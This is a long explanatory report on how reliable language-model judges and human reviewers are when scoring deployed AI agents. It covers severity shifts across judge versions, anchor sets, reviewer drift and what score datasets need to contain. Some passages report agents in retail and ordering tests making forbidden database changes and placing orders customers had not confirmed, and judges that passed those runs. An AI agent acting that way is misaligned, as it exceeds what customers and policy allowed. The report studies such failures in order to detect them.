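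A firm without human votes might trust a result if judges from two companies both reach it. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of models for which the votes had a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree gained nothing. Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and matched the voters on only seven of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 pairs without a result. Seven of the remaining eight matched the voters. If two judges often fail to agree, the firm knows that at least one is unreliable but not which one.

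Differences in design may explain why rankings survived in two of these studies but not in the third. Maganti and colleagues gave their judges the programs' real outputs, and Yu and colleagues gave theirs a checklist. In each of these studies, software determined part of the result and both judges came from OpenAI. Han and Kim used judges from three companies and asked them only a general question about which answer served the user better. They also compared the judges' rankings with people's preferences instead of another judge's.

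When models' scores are close, their ranking can change even if the judge stays the same. On the full Arena-Hard table of 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in Yorke's three default runs, because several other models scored within about two points of it.

### Severity and new versions of the judge

If the retailer wants to know whether its agent scores above 80, a change in the level of the scores matters even when their order stays the same. To measure how large such differences can be, Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points less, a spread of 219 points.

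A firm that chose its judge by correlation with human scores would have missed this. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, and Sonnet 4.6's was slightly higher than Llama's. Correlation measures whether two graders score the same essays relatively high or low, so a constant difference between their scores doesn't affect it.

Because every judge marked every essay several times, Sunkavalli could separate sources of variance that *CyclicJudge* had to leave combined in its residual. Differences between essays and between their set topics made up 60% of the variance, judge severity 17%, and consistent disagreements between judges about particular essays 14%. Repeat noise made up 8%, and it is the only part that more readings by the same judge would reduce.

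Two trained people had scored some of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. On the same essays, the averages of the most lenient and harshest of the 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The extremes of 11 judges would be expected to be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation for the judges was still about 8 to 15 times as large. Severity also depended on the wording of the rubric. Paraphrasing it left the order of the judges from lenient to harsh mostly intact for the Portuguese essays (τ = 0.89), but much less so for the English ones (τ = 0.56).

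The panel included several older and newer versions of the same judge, which is the situation the retailer faces when its supplier releases an update:

| Old version | New version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
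| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would plausibly produce, and their direction was unpredictable. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average would have fallen by 133 points even if they wrote equally well.

In four of the five cases, agreement with human scores also changed. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, which would have made the updates hard to notice.

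These updates all had new names. To catch updates under an unchanged name, Sunkavalli had every judge mark the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection. The check found no such updates, though it did reveal the withdrawal of Sonnet 4, which a single ordinary request would also have revealed.

For each of the five known updates, Sunkavalli compared the two versions' scores on the same 20 essays, using a paired test based on each essay's change in score. This check would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

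This is because the changes for individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 points, even in the steadiest pair of versions. The average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is four standard errors. The retailer should therefore decide how small a change it needs to notice before deciding how many transcripts to keep for this purpose.

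A firm that knows the size of a shift can correct the average. In Sunkavalli's tests, calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline, except for a typical error of about 7 points in any one calibration.

Individual scores improved much less. Across the panel, the same kind of correction reduced the typical error against human scores only from 191 points to 160, because adding a constant doesn't change which essays a judge overrates. With a pass mark of 600, essays that the human graders passed but Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the total before correction and 10% after. But after correction, Nova Lite also passed another 16% that the human graders had failed.

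### Repeatable verdicts that miss forbidden actions

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In Yu and colleagues' study, an expert read 120 of the transcripts and reached the same verdict as GPT-5.6 Sol on 106 of them. However, Sol had passed only 33 of these runs, and the expert failed ten of those. The team had used these transcripts to refine the judge, so it may do worse on others.

Im's study of simulated airline and retail customers, which found that a judge passed runs with forbidden database changes, shows how wide the gap between repeatability and validity can be. Im scored all 2,160 runs in four ways:

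- The benchmark's own program compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A GPT-4.1 mini judge read the transcript.
- The same judge read the transcript together with the company's policy.
- A simple rule, here called the write check, compared whether the task required a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

When the judge without the policy scored each run twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of runs. Nearly all the disagreements were among the 1,007 runs that the program failed, of which the judge passed 929.

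Im's counts also show that the judge passed about 96% of all runs, which explains much of its consistency. A judge that passed 96% of runs at random would agree with itself about 92% of the time.

The program could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. For each run they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled disagreements in a meeting. The policy question was the hardest. They agreed on it for only 65% of runs at first, and for 74% after clarifying the criterion.

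The benchmark's program agreed with the human labels about whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 82% of all runs, the write check in 77%, and the judge in 58%. Passing every run would have matched the labels in 57%. Giving the judge the policy raised its agreement to 62%. None of the four methods did better on the policy question than a rule that called every run compliant.

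Im then tried stronger judges on the 120 labelled runs, giving them the full transcripts. Eleven of these runs contained a forbidden database change, and the agent had done everything right in 55.

| Scoring method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
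| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's program | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change, but it did so by failing nearly everything. The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges, so a firm can't assume that adding a policy to the prompt will affect its next judge the way it affects its current one.

The table overstates how well the write check works. Im counted a forbidden change only when the people objected to the agent's decision and the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. The write check fails every run that meets the second condition, so it could not have missed any of the 11. It doesn't test whether a change had the right content, and it missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. It also uses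 one item from the answer key, so the retailer could use a similar check only for requests where it knows in advance whether a change should follow.

### Changing what counts as an error

A judge can apply its rubric accurately and still give a study the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues compared two ways to submit customers' requests, and 25 of 120 runs passed when the surrounding software submitted the requests, but only one passed when the agent did. The original rubric caused much of this gap by penalising agents for submitting requests themselves. When the researchers removed those checks and re-scored the saved transcripts, the figures were 25 and 22, a difference that chance could easily explain.

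For a similar reason, Rodrigues had to drop the claim that agents make more false statements when they read one another's messages. In the experiments, three agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and a travel advisor. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, such as Lisbon instead of Barcelona.

A judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and counted every statement that contradicted one of them. The average share of contradicted facts rose from 0.289 when the agents worked separately to 0.554 when they saw all of each other's outputs. Rodrigues took this as evidence that the wrong destination had spread from one agent to the others. But the judge also counted a contradiction when a planner wrote that the booking agent had Lisbon while the task said Barcelona.

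The corrected rubric gives each fact one of four labels: the output asserts a wrong value as its own, attributes a wrong value to someone else, gives the right value, or doesn't mention the fact. The original judge's question covers the first two together. Three judges applied the new labels, and by their scores, sharing messages raised the combined rate of wrong values by 0.200. All of the increase came from wrong values attributed to someone else, which rose by 0.220.

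Reports alone could produce almost the whole effect. The wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and its airport. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judges read. If all of those outputs mentioned the wrong city and airport, the rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8, or 0.208. The measured contribution of the two agents' reports was 0.204. Of their 50 outputs in the main experiment with shared messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it.

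Rodrigues could find this out only because this version of the experiment, unlike the first, had saved the outputs. Each of the original judge's flags recorded that a fact was contradicted, but not whether the agent believed the wrong value or was reporting it, so no statistical correction could have recovered that distinction from the scores.

The new result is less certain than the finding that the old one contained an error. When Rodrigues had two Claude models judge the outputs with six versions of the prompt each, one of the 12 combinations showed a small increase in asserted errors. Many of one judge's answers also broke off partway. In 80 new trials, the rate of asserted errors fell by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an error, but rose by 0.016 if one was enough. The combined rate, which also includes reports, rose under both rules.

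All of these labels come from language models. Before the re-scoring began, Rodrigues had set aside 120 outputs for a person to label, but nobody has labelled them yet. The judges agreed well with one another about which errors an agent had asserted, but they could share a mistake about the difference between reporting an error and asserting it. For example, one planner's summary line gave the destination as Lisbon "per Booking Agent". The judges called this a report, though a traveller who read the plan might well have booked a flight to Lisbon.

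## Scoring agents in service over months

Researchers in a laboratory can keep the test fixed and let only the agent change, but when an agent is in service, the customers, the software and the judge can all change between March and September. Nobody can recreate the conditions in March to find out which of these changed the average score.

Only saved conversations can be re-scored, and recording errors can distort the new scores. Zhang and Esposito mention a defect in the system that recorded the job-interviewing agent they studied. When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording overwrote the first. A reviewer who saw only the second recording might blame the agent for the recording system's fault, and so might anyone who scored the same file later.

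### Five months of job interviews

The agent, Zara, interviews applicants by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Zhang and Esposito track the agent's "reliability", meaning how dependably it works, not how repeatable the scores are.

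Engineers released three new versions in those months. The share of interviews that were for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. The reviewers also changed. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over roughly half of the scoring. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

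The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between individual recordings. But in the batches that both reviewers scored, reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's. After adjusting for the reviewers and smoothing out some of the noise, Zhang and Esposito found that the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between the end of March and 10 August, with a standard error of 0.07.

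### How a new reviewer can look like a worse agent

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the agent's quality in that batch, plus the reviewer's severity, plus noise. The change in the average score between two batches is then

change in average = (θ₂ − θ₁) + Σ (s₂ − s₁)γ + noise

Here θ is the agent's quality, s is the share of a batch that a given reviewer scored, and γ is that reviewer's severity, which is negative for a strict reviewer. The sum runs over all reviewers. If each reviewer's share stays the same, severity cancels and the middle term is zero.

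On 9 May, reviewer A scored all the recordings. On 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. Reviewer B's scores are 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's, so the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The agent improved by 0.48 on reviewer A's scale between the two dates, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded).

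The two terms can be separated because the reviewers overlapped. Both scored interviews from the same fortnight, so they were judging the same agent, and the difference between their averages measures how much stricter one is than the other. Reviewer A's scores from May and August then show how much the agent changed. If reviewer A had left on the day reviewer B arrived, they would have had no batch in common, and the scores would have looked the same whether reviewer B was stricter or the agent had become worse.

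The two reviewers worked on the same batches but never scored the same recording. In the largest batch, which had 335 recordings, reviewer B scored 188 and reviewer A scored the other 147. The comparison therefore depends on neither reviewer getting harder interviews than the other.

A single correction for how strict each reviewer was would also have been wrong for parts of the checklist. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than reviewer A on delays before the agent's replies, but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The two agreed closely on whether the video froze, which requires little judgment. Reviewer B flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than reviewer A.

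### When severity changes

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. Zhang and Esposito could test part of this assumption by comparing the two reviewers in each of the nine batches they shared. The gap in severity ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.015).

This matters little for the five-month trend, because the gap didn't grow or shrink steadily, but it matters more for single batches. In the 1 June batch, reviewer B scored half of the recordings and the gap was 0.53. If that was the true gap, correcting by 0.79 made the agent look 0.13 standard deviations too good, which is well over half the change around the largest release.

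Comparing the reviewers with each other can't reveal a shared drift. Suppose both gradually got used to the agent's pauses and became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month. The gap between them would stay the same, and the adjusted scores would rise by 0.1 a month even if the agent never improved. The adjusted trend in the study was 0.102 a month. Reviewer A's scores alone give a trend of 0.124, which doesn't depend on the adjustment for reviewer B, but reviewer A may also have changed.

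Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence that didn't come from reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This makes a real improvement more likely, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the number of interview tickets didn't fall. Interviews and technical tickets grew faster. The applicants were also changing, and some groups may complain more readily than others.

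The index also masked a change in critical failures, which rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August. Around the April release, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations even though critical failures became more common.

### Scoring the old transcripts again every month

It would have been more direct to give reviewer A fifty of the March recordings again in August, mixed in with the new ones. Higher scores the second time would have meant that reviewer A had become more lenient. A fixed set of old transcripts that the judge scores again in every period is called an anchor set.

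Suppose the retailer draws 100 conversations at random from February and has its judge score them in March and again in June, along with 400 new conversations each time:

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversations | 82.0 | 78.0 | −4.0 |
| Anchor set | 81.0 | 74.5 | −6.5 |

The anchor conversations are the same, so the judge has become 6.5 points harsher. Subtracting this shift from the raw change gives −4.0 − (−6.5) = +2.5. Conversations in June were therefore probably slightly better than in March, even though the dashboard shows a four-point decline.

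"Probably" is needed because both changes contain noise. If scores of new conversations have a standard deviation of 15, each monthly average has a standard error of 0.75, and the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 1.06. If the change in an anchor conversation's score has a standard deviation of 8, the average change has a standard error of 0.80. The combined standard error is √(1.06² + 0.80²) = 1.33, so the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 5.1. The retailer can therefore rule out a four-point decline, though the evidence is not quite enough to be sure of an improvement.

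The correction also doesn't account for changes in what customers ask for. If June's requests were easier, some of the 2.5 points are due to the requests rather than the agent.

Subtracting the anchor set's change in score can also fail when the judge changes more for some requests than for others. Suppose the new judge gives refused refunds 20 points less and scores everything else as before. If refused refunds make up 10% of the anchor set, its average falls by 2 points. If a shorter refund window has raised their share of June's conversations to 25%, June's average falls by 5. Subtracting 2 leaves a false decline of 3 points. The retailer can avoid this by measuring the judge's drift separately for each kind of request and weighting the results by June's mix, provided the anchor set has enough of each kind.

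The anchor set needs occasional additions, because new kinds of request may have no counterpart in it. The retailer should score the old and new anchors in the same month before retiring any, because that month links the two sets. Each link adds error. Four links with a standard error of 0.80 each give a total standard error of 1.60, so some of the original conversations are worth keeping for as long as possible.

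### Where the idea comes from

Long-running school tests with written answers have the same problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested American pupils in mathematics, science and reading since the 1970s and in writing since 1984. If this year's scorers are stricter than those of four years ago, pupils can seem to have learned less.

NAEP uses trend scoring, which its science documentation describes as "replication of scoring from prior assessment years". The scoring system shows current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier test, and NAEP compares the new scores with the old ones. The science documentation lists questions from 1996 whose answers scorers marked again in 2000. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers a longer gap, with nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again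 in 2020.

NCES, the statistics agency that runs the test, doesn't expect perfect agreement, because two scorers in the same year also disagree. For questions worth two or three points, NCES wants agreement across years to be within 8 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year. For questions worth four to six points, the limit is 10 percent. But an agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. New scorers who lower 5% of the marks agree with the old scorers as often as those who change 5% in both directions, but only the first group lowers the average, so the retailer also needs the average change.

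TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, also re-scores old answers. TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center (2024) requires countries to keep the scoring guides for repeated questions unchanged and to apply them in the same way. *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports that old and new scores matched for 97% of fourth-grade mathematics answers on average. Agreement on a single question can be much lower than the average. In *TIMSS 2011 Trend Scoring Reliability for the Fourth Grade Constructed-response Science Items*, Italy's agreement averaged 91% but was 49% on its lowest question.

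Re-scoring many answers doesn't help if they all come from a few questions. Education Week (2000) reported that the acting head of NCES had lost confidence in the long-term writing trend, partly because it was based on only five or six test questions. An anchor set of 1,000 conversations about late parcels would have a similar weakness.

Trained human scorers don't necessarily drift much. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, in which the testing company Measurement Incorporated summarizes its own research, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales between 432 and 582 points long. By comparison, one update of a model judge lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000 in Sunkavalli's study.

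Choosing the old answers badly can make scorers seem to have drifted when they haven't. Testing agencies often choose answers by their old scores, for instance by taking equal numbers from each score level. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which scores of 1 or 2 are no better than coin tosses. If 90 of the 100 chosen answers first got a 2, their old average is 1.9 and their new average is 1.5, so the scorers seem to have become stricter. If 80 of them first got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same scorers seem more lenient. Real scores depend less on luck, but any set of unusually high scores includes some lucky ones, which tend to fall on a second reading.

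A random draw avoids the problem. If the retailer wants more low-scoring conversations in its anchor set, it can score everything twice at the start, choose by the first score and use the second as the baseline. Similarly, Donoghue and Sgammato take answers that first got the same mark and compare their later marks with second marks from the original year. In their simulations this worked, while the usual comparison of old and new scores did not. They note that the problem also arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another. Reweighting the answers is another option, but Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that the usual significance tests may still be wrong afterwards.

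### One score per answer in a bank lobby

Without repeated scoring, it is hard to tell which score differences are real, even at a single point in time. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist that serves visitors in the lobby of an international financial institution. The pilot of the method, called PSA-Eval, used 27 prepared questions rather than visitors' own, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. A model judge scored each of the 81 answers out of 24.

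The average score was 23.15, but in 14 of the 27 groups the answers in the three languages got different scores, and in five groups the gap between the highest and lowest was at least three points. The largest gap was nine points, on an emotionally charged question whose English answer got 24, the Mandarin 23 and the Cantonese 15. The judge still labelled the Cantonese answer "excellent" in its separate risk rating. It also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency across languages, but it received only one language at a time, so it couldn't compare them.

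Meng reports a single batch and no repeated scoring. The gap between the highest and lowest of three scores can't be negative, so random noise alone makes the average gap greater than zero. If all three answers were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average gap would be about 1.3 points. Meng's average was 1.33. Noise of that size wouldn't explain the nine-point gap, but that was the largest of 27 gaps, and one odd score could have caused it.

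Scoring the 81 saved answers five times each would take 405 judge calls and show which gaps persist. If the Cantonese answer kept getting about 15, the cause would probably be something in its text, although the judge might simply be harsher on Cantonese. A person fluent in all three languages could check that. Meng would have to ask the receptionist the questions again to find out whether it usually answers worse in Cantonese, because the pilot has only one answer per question and language. Meng presents the gaps as candidates for human review, which had not yet taken place, and single scores can't support a stronger claim.

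### What an audio judge didn't hear

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) scored recordings instead of text. They used 152 conversations between Salesforce's customer-support voice agent and simulated callers, plus 57 clips whose sound they had deliberately damaged. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all 209 from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

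On six of the eight qualities, Gemini's score was within one point of the average human score in 60% to 92% of sessions. This agreement is less impressive because the people gave high marks to nearly everything. For the pronunciation of names and numbers, their average was at least 4 in 191 of the 209 sessions. A judge that always gave a 5 would therefore have been within one point in 91% of sessions, compared with 67% for Gemini.

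The damaged clips are more informative. Sayyad and colleagues counted a defect as noticed if the score fell by at least one point from that of the undamaged recording. When they distorted the agent's voice by cutting off its loudest peaks, the human raters' average score for audio clarity fell on all eight clips and Gemini's fell on none, so a company that tracked only Gemini's clarity score would have missed the distortion. With heavy background noise, the human raters' pronunciation scores fell on all eight clips and Gemini's again fell on none. Both defects did lower Gemini's scores in other categories, such as naturalness on four of the eight distorted clips and audio clarity on all eight noisy ones.

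Gemini scored each recording once, at temperature 1. Sayyad and colleagues argue that a model should be more consistent than people because it doesn't get tired, but they didn't test this by repeating the scoring. Repeats would also have shown how often a score drops by a point when nothing is wrong with the sound. Without that figure, we can't rule out luck for some of the defects Gemini seemed to catch, though luck is a less likely explanation for the ones it missed completely.

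They had two other Gemini models score all the recordings, as a company would do with an anchor set before replacing its judge. On audio clarity, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 4.14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.81, although their rankings of the sessions matched the human rankings about equally well. A company that switched from Flash to Pro would have seen its average clarity score fall by 1.33 points with no change in the agent.

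### Failures that the judge noted and the system ignored

An anchor set shows whether a judge has changed, but an unchanged judge can still miss the same failures every month. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026; a different Zhang) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. Software generated the conversations, with more difficult cases than real customers would bring. People then read the transcripts and compared their findings with those of the automatic quality check.

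The check caught two of the nine recurring problems found in one batch. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 6% to 55%. In a larger batch of 100 conversations with 23 confirmed defects, the check failed none of the conversations.

Most of the failures the judge missed involved more than one message. The agent placed orders the customer hadn't clearly confirmed, refused to place clearly confirmed ones, and listed items in the basket that nobody had ordered. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway, so a safe reply depended on what was already in the basket. The judge did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

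The judge recorded more problems than the check reported. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with confirmations or the basket. Its rubric had only three categories: understanding the request, brand voice and personalisation. It scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These notes and scores could not have blocked anything, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. The figure of 0 out of 23 therefore reflects how the company connected its software rather than the judge's ability to detect problems.

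Connecting the notes to the check might introduce false alarms. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, but when two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the two samples are comparable, many of the judge's notes were false alarms, even allowing for defects that both people missed.

Zhang and colleagues also consider whether statistics could correct the reported failure rate. The standard formula is

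true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad conversations that the check fails, and specificity is the share of good ones that it passes. If a check with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 1 fails 10% of conversations, the true rate of bad conversations is 50%. If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the true rate is 33%. But if the check never fails anything, the formula for the true rate gives zero or less. A dashboard that shows no failures for six months could therefore mean that the agent is excellent or that the check is disconnected.

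Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and having the judge re-score a human-labelled set of the same conversations, but they haven't done this yet. They expect it to fix the labels but not to find many more of the failures that span several messages.

Missing categories can mislead human reviewers too. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers also scored a test version of the interviewing agent while engineers were working on how it reconnected dropped calls. Their overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 10, but the nine checklist scores barely moved. If the form had contained only the checklist, the scores would have shown almost nothing wrong.

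## Datasets that contain scores but no text

After comparing its two judge versions, the retailer has a table of 2,000 scores. It can't publish the 200 customer conversations, but it may be able to publish the table. The columns included with the scores determine how much outsiders can do with the table.

### What each row needs

One row might contain transcript T014, task K07, agent A2, run 3, judge configuration J1, repeat 4, session S22, the criterion "followed the refund policy", a score of 7 and the status "complete". A separate page has to define the codes, list the lowest and highest possible scores, and specify whether higher is better. Real customers don't repeat their conversations, so in rows for their transcripts the task column can hold the kind of request, and every run number is 1.

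| Missing column | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Nobody can tell which scores are repeats of each other, so repeat variance is unknown |
| Task | Nobody can compare two agents task by task |
| Agent | Differences between versions look like ordinary variation |
| Run | A second attempt at a task looks like a second reading of the first attempt |
| Judge configuration | A harsher judge looks like a worse agent |
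| Repeat | A row that someone copied by accident looks like a second reading with the same result |
| Session | Scores that moved together look independent |
| Criterion | Only a total remains, and opposite changes can cancel inside it |
| Raw score | The effects of rounding or rescaling look like the judge's own choices |
| Status | Failed scorings disappear, and the rest may be an easier set |

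The agent code has to identify more than the model, because the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work can also affect its scores. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two such systems. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in one of them.

The judge code needs similar care. Gibert and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as one of their judges of bankers' slide decks. Six companies hosted it, and one of them supplied 97 of the model's 255 records. Gibert and colleagues logged the host for every call, so an analyst could check whether the model's scores differed between hosts.

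Separate criterion scores reveal some errors that a total would hide. Gibert and colleagues compared the sum of each judge's criterion scores with the total the judge had stated. Claude Haiku had added wrongly in 12 of 31 complete records, and Opus in none of 357. Sunkavalli used criterion scores to look for the halo effect, in which one overall impression of an essay influences all its sub-scores. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation between sub-scores from 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive judges.

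The raw score matters because researchers often convert scores before analysing them. In Sayyad and colleagues' study of voice recordings, Gemini rated overall fidelity as 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers converted these to 1, 3 and 5 to match the human scale. A reader with only the converted scores might conclude that Gemini avoids 2 and 4.

Their study also shows why a table needs a column for any special condition. The human raters agreed moderately about which recordings had clear audio, with an average correlation of 0.47. But this was mostly because they could hear the damage that the researchers had deliberately added to 57 recordings. Without those recordings, the correlation fell to 0.07, so the raters hardly agreed about ordinary calls.

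Failed scorings can change a result as much as the choice of judge. In Zhu's test with short science answers, software couldn't extract ten clean verdicts from 30 of the judge's 210 outputs. With a pass mark of six out of ten, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 90.0% of the other 180 answers. Across all 210, the figure is 85.2% if an unreadable output counts as a fail, or 77.1% if it counts as a wrong decision.

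Zhu's public file, which includes the text of the answers, keeps the 30 rows with blank scores, so readers can decide how to handle them. The blanks are not random, since they include all 14 answers to each of two questions. But the file doesn't contain the judge's raw outputs, so readers can't tell whether those outputs were cut off, in the wrong format or refusals. A status column with a separate code for each of these would have shown the reason without publishing more text.

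### Reliability from nine numbers

Suppose one judge scored three transcripts three times each:

| Transcript | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 7 | 7.333 | 0.333 |
| B | 4, 4, 5 | 4.333 | 0.333 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9.000 | 0.000 |

The average of the three variances is the repeat variance, 0.222.

The overall average is 6.889. The squared distances of the three transcript averages from it are 0.198, 6.531 and 4.457, which add up to 11.185. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of transcripts, gives a variance of 5.593. Repeat noise that remains after averaging three scores accounts for 0.222/3, or 0.074, of this. Subtracting it leaves a between-transcript variance of 5.519.

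The reliability of a single score is therefore

5.519 / (5.519 + 0.222) = 0.961

and that of an average of three scores is 5.519/5.593, or 0.987. Nobody needs to know what the conversations were about to work this out. Three transcripts are very few, though. The usual 95% interval for the single-score reliability runs from 0.76 to 0.999, and even that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

If someone loses the transcript codes and groups the same nine scores as (7, 4, 9), (8, 4, 9) and (7, 5, 9), the overall average is still 6.889, but the variance within the groups becomes 5.778. The group averages have a variance of only 0.037, and subtracting 5.778/3 from it gives −1.889. A variance can't be negative, so analysts normally replace such an estimate with zero. The reliability then falls from 0.961 to zero, although the scores haven't changed.

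Negative variance estimates also occur in correctly labelled data when the true variance is small. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, so they report a run variance of exactly zero for Gemini and Claude on MT-Bench. Their published table doesn't show how far below zero an estimate was, but anyone with the individual scores could calculate it. The negative values are needed when combining several studies, because replacing them with zero makes the average too high.

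A table of averages is even less informative. An average of 7.333 could come from scores of 7, 8 and 7, or from 10, 10 and 2, so it doesn't show how consistent the judge is. The same problem affects agents' success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had succeeded half the time on every task, its average could have been the same. A company choosing tasks for the agent would want to know which is true, and would need the results of individual runs to find out.

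### What researchers have released

Score releases differ in how easily outsiders can get the missing text. Han and Kim make it easiest. They release every verdict, an identifier for each pair of answers, their analysis code, and their original plan with its later changes. They leave out the requests and answers, but anyone can look these up in a public Chatbot Arena dataset, and the paper gives the exact version.

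Sunkavalli's release includes the Portuguese essays because their licence permits copying. The English essays come from a 2012 competition whose rules forbid redistribution, so Sunkavalli supplies their scores with the competition's essay numbers and a script that adds the text once a user has the original file. The script first checks that the file is the right one.

Sunkavalli tested whether the judges had memorised the essays by giving them the first 150 words of an essay and asking them to continue it. The release includes measurements of how much the continuations overlapped with the originals, but not the continuations themselves, which might have reproduced parts of the restricted text.

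Sayyad and colleagues describe a public dataset of ratings, prompts and analysis scripts. The three human raters appear as R1, R2 and R3, and a hash replaces each session's identifier. One file lists the ratings for each session, and most of the others contain finished results. Salesforce keeps the original recordings private because they contain output from an agent in live use, but researchers can apply for restricted access. Each Gemini model scored each recording only once, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much a model's scores vary when it rates the same recording again.

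Gibert and colleagues release the least, offering anonymised scores, analysis scripts and a list of exclusions on request. These cover 187 records from development and 1,479 from the later comparison of judges. The decks, the judges' written verdicts and the material behind the decks stay private because they name banks and companies. The program that extracted the scores from the verdicts is also private. Outsiders can check the calculations, but not whether the program extracted each score correctly.

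| Study | Available | Kept back | Can outsiders get the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | Verdicts and identifiers | Requests and answers | Yes, from a public dataset |
| Sunkavalli | All scores and the Portuguese essays | English essays | Yes, from the competition file |
| Sayyad and colleagues | Coded ratings and prompts | Original recordings | Only with permission |
| Gibert and colleagues | Anonymised scores, on request | Decks and written verdicts | No |

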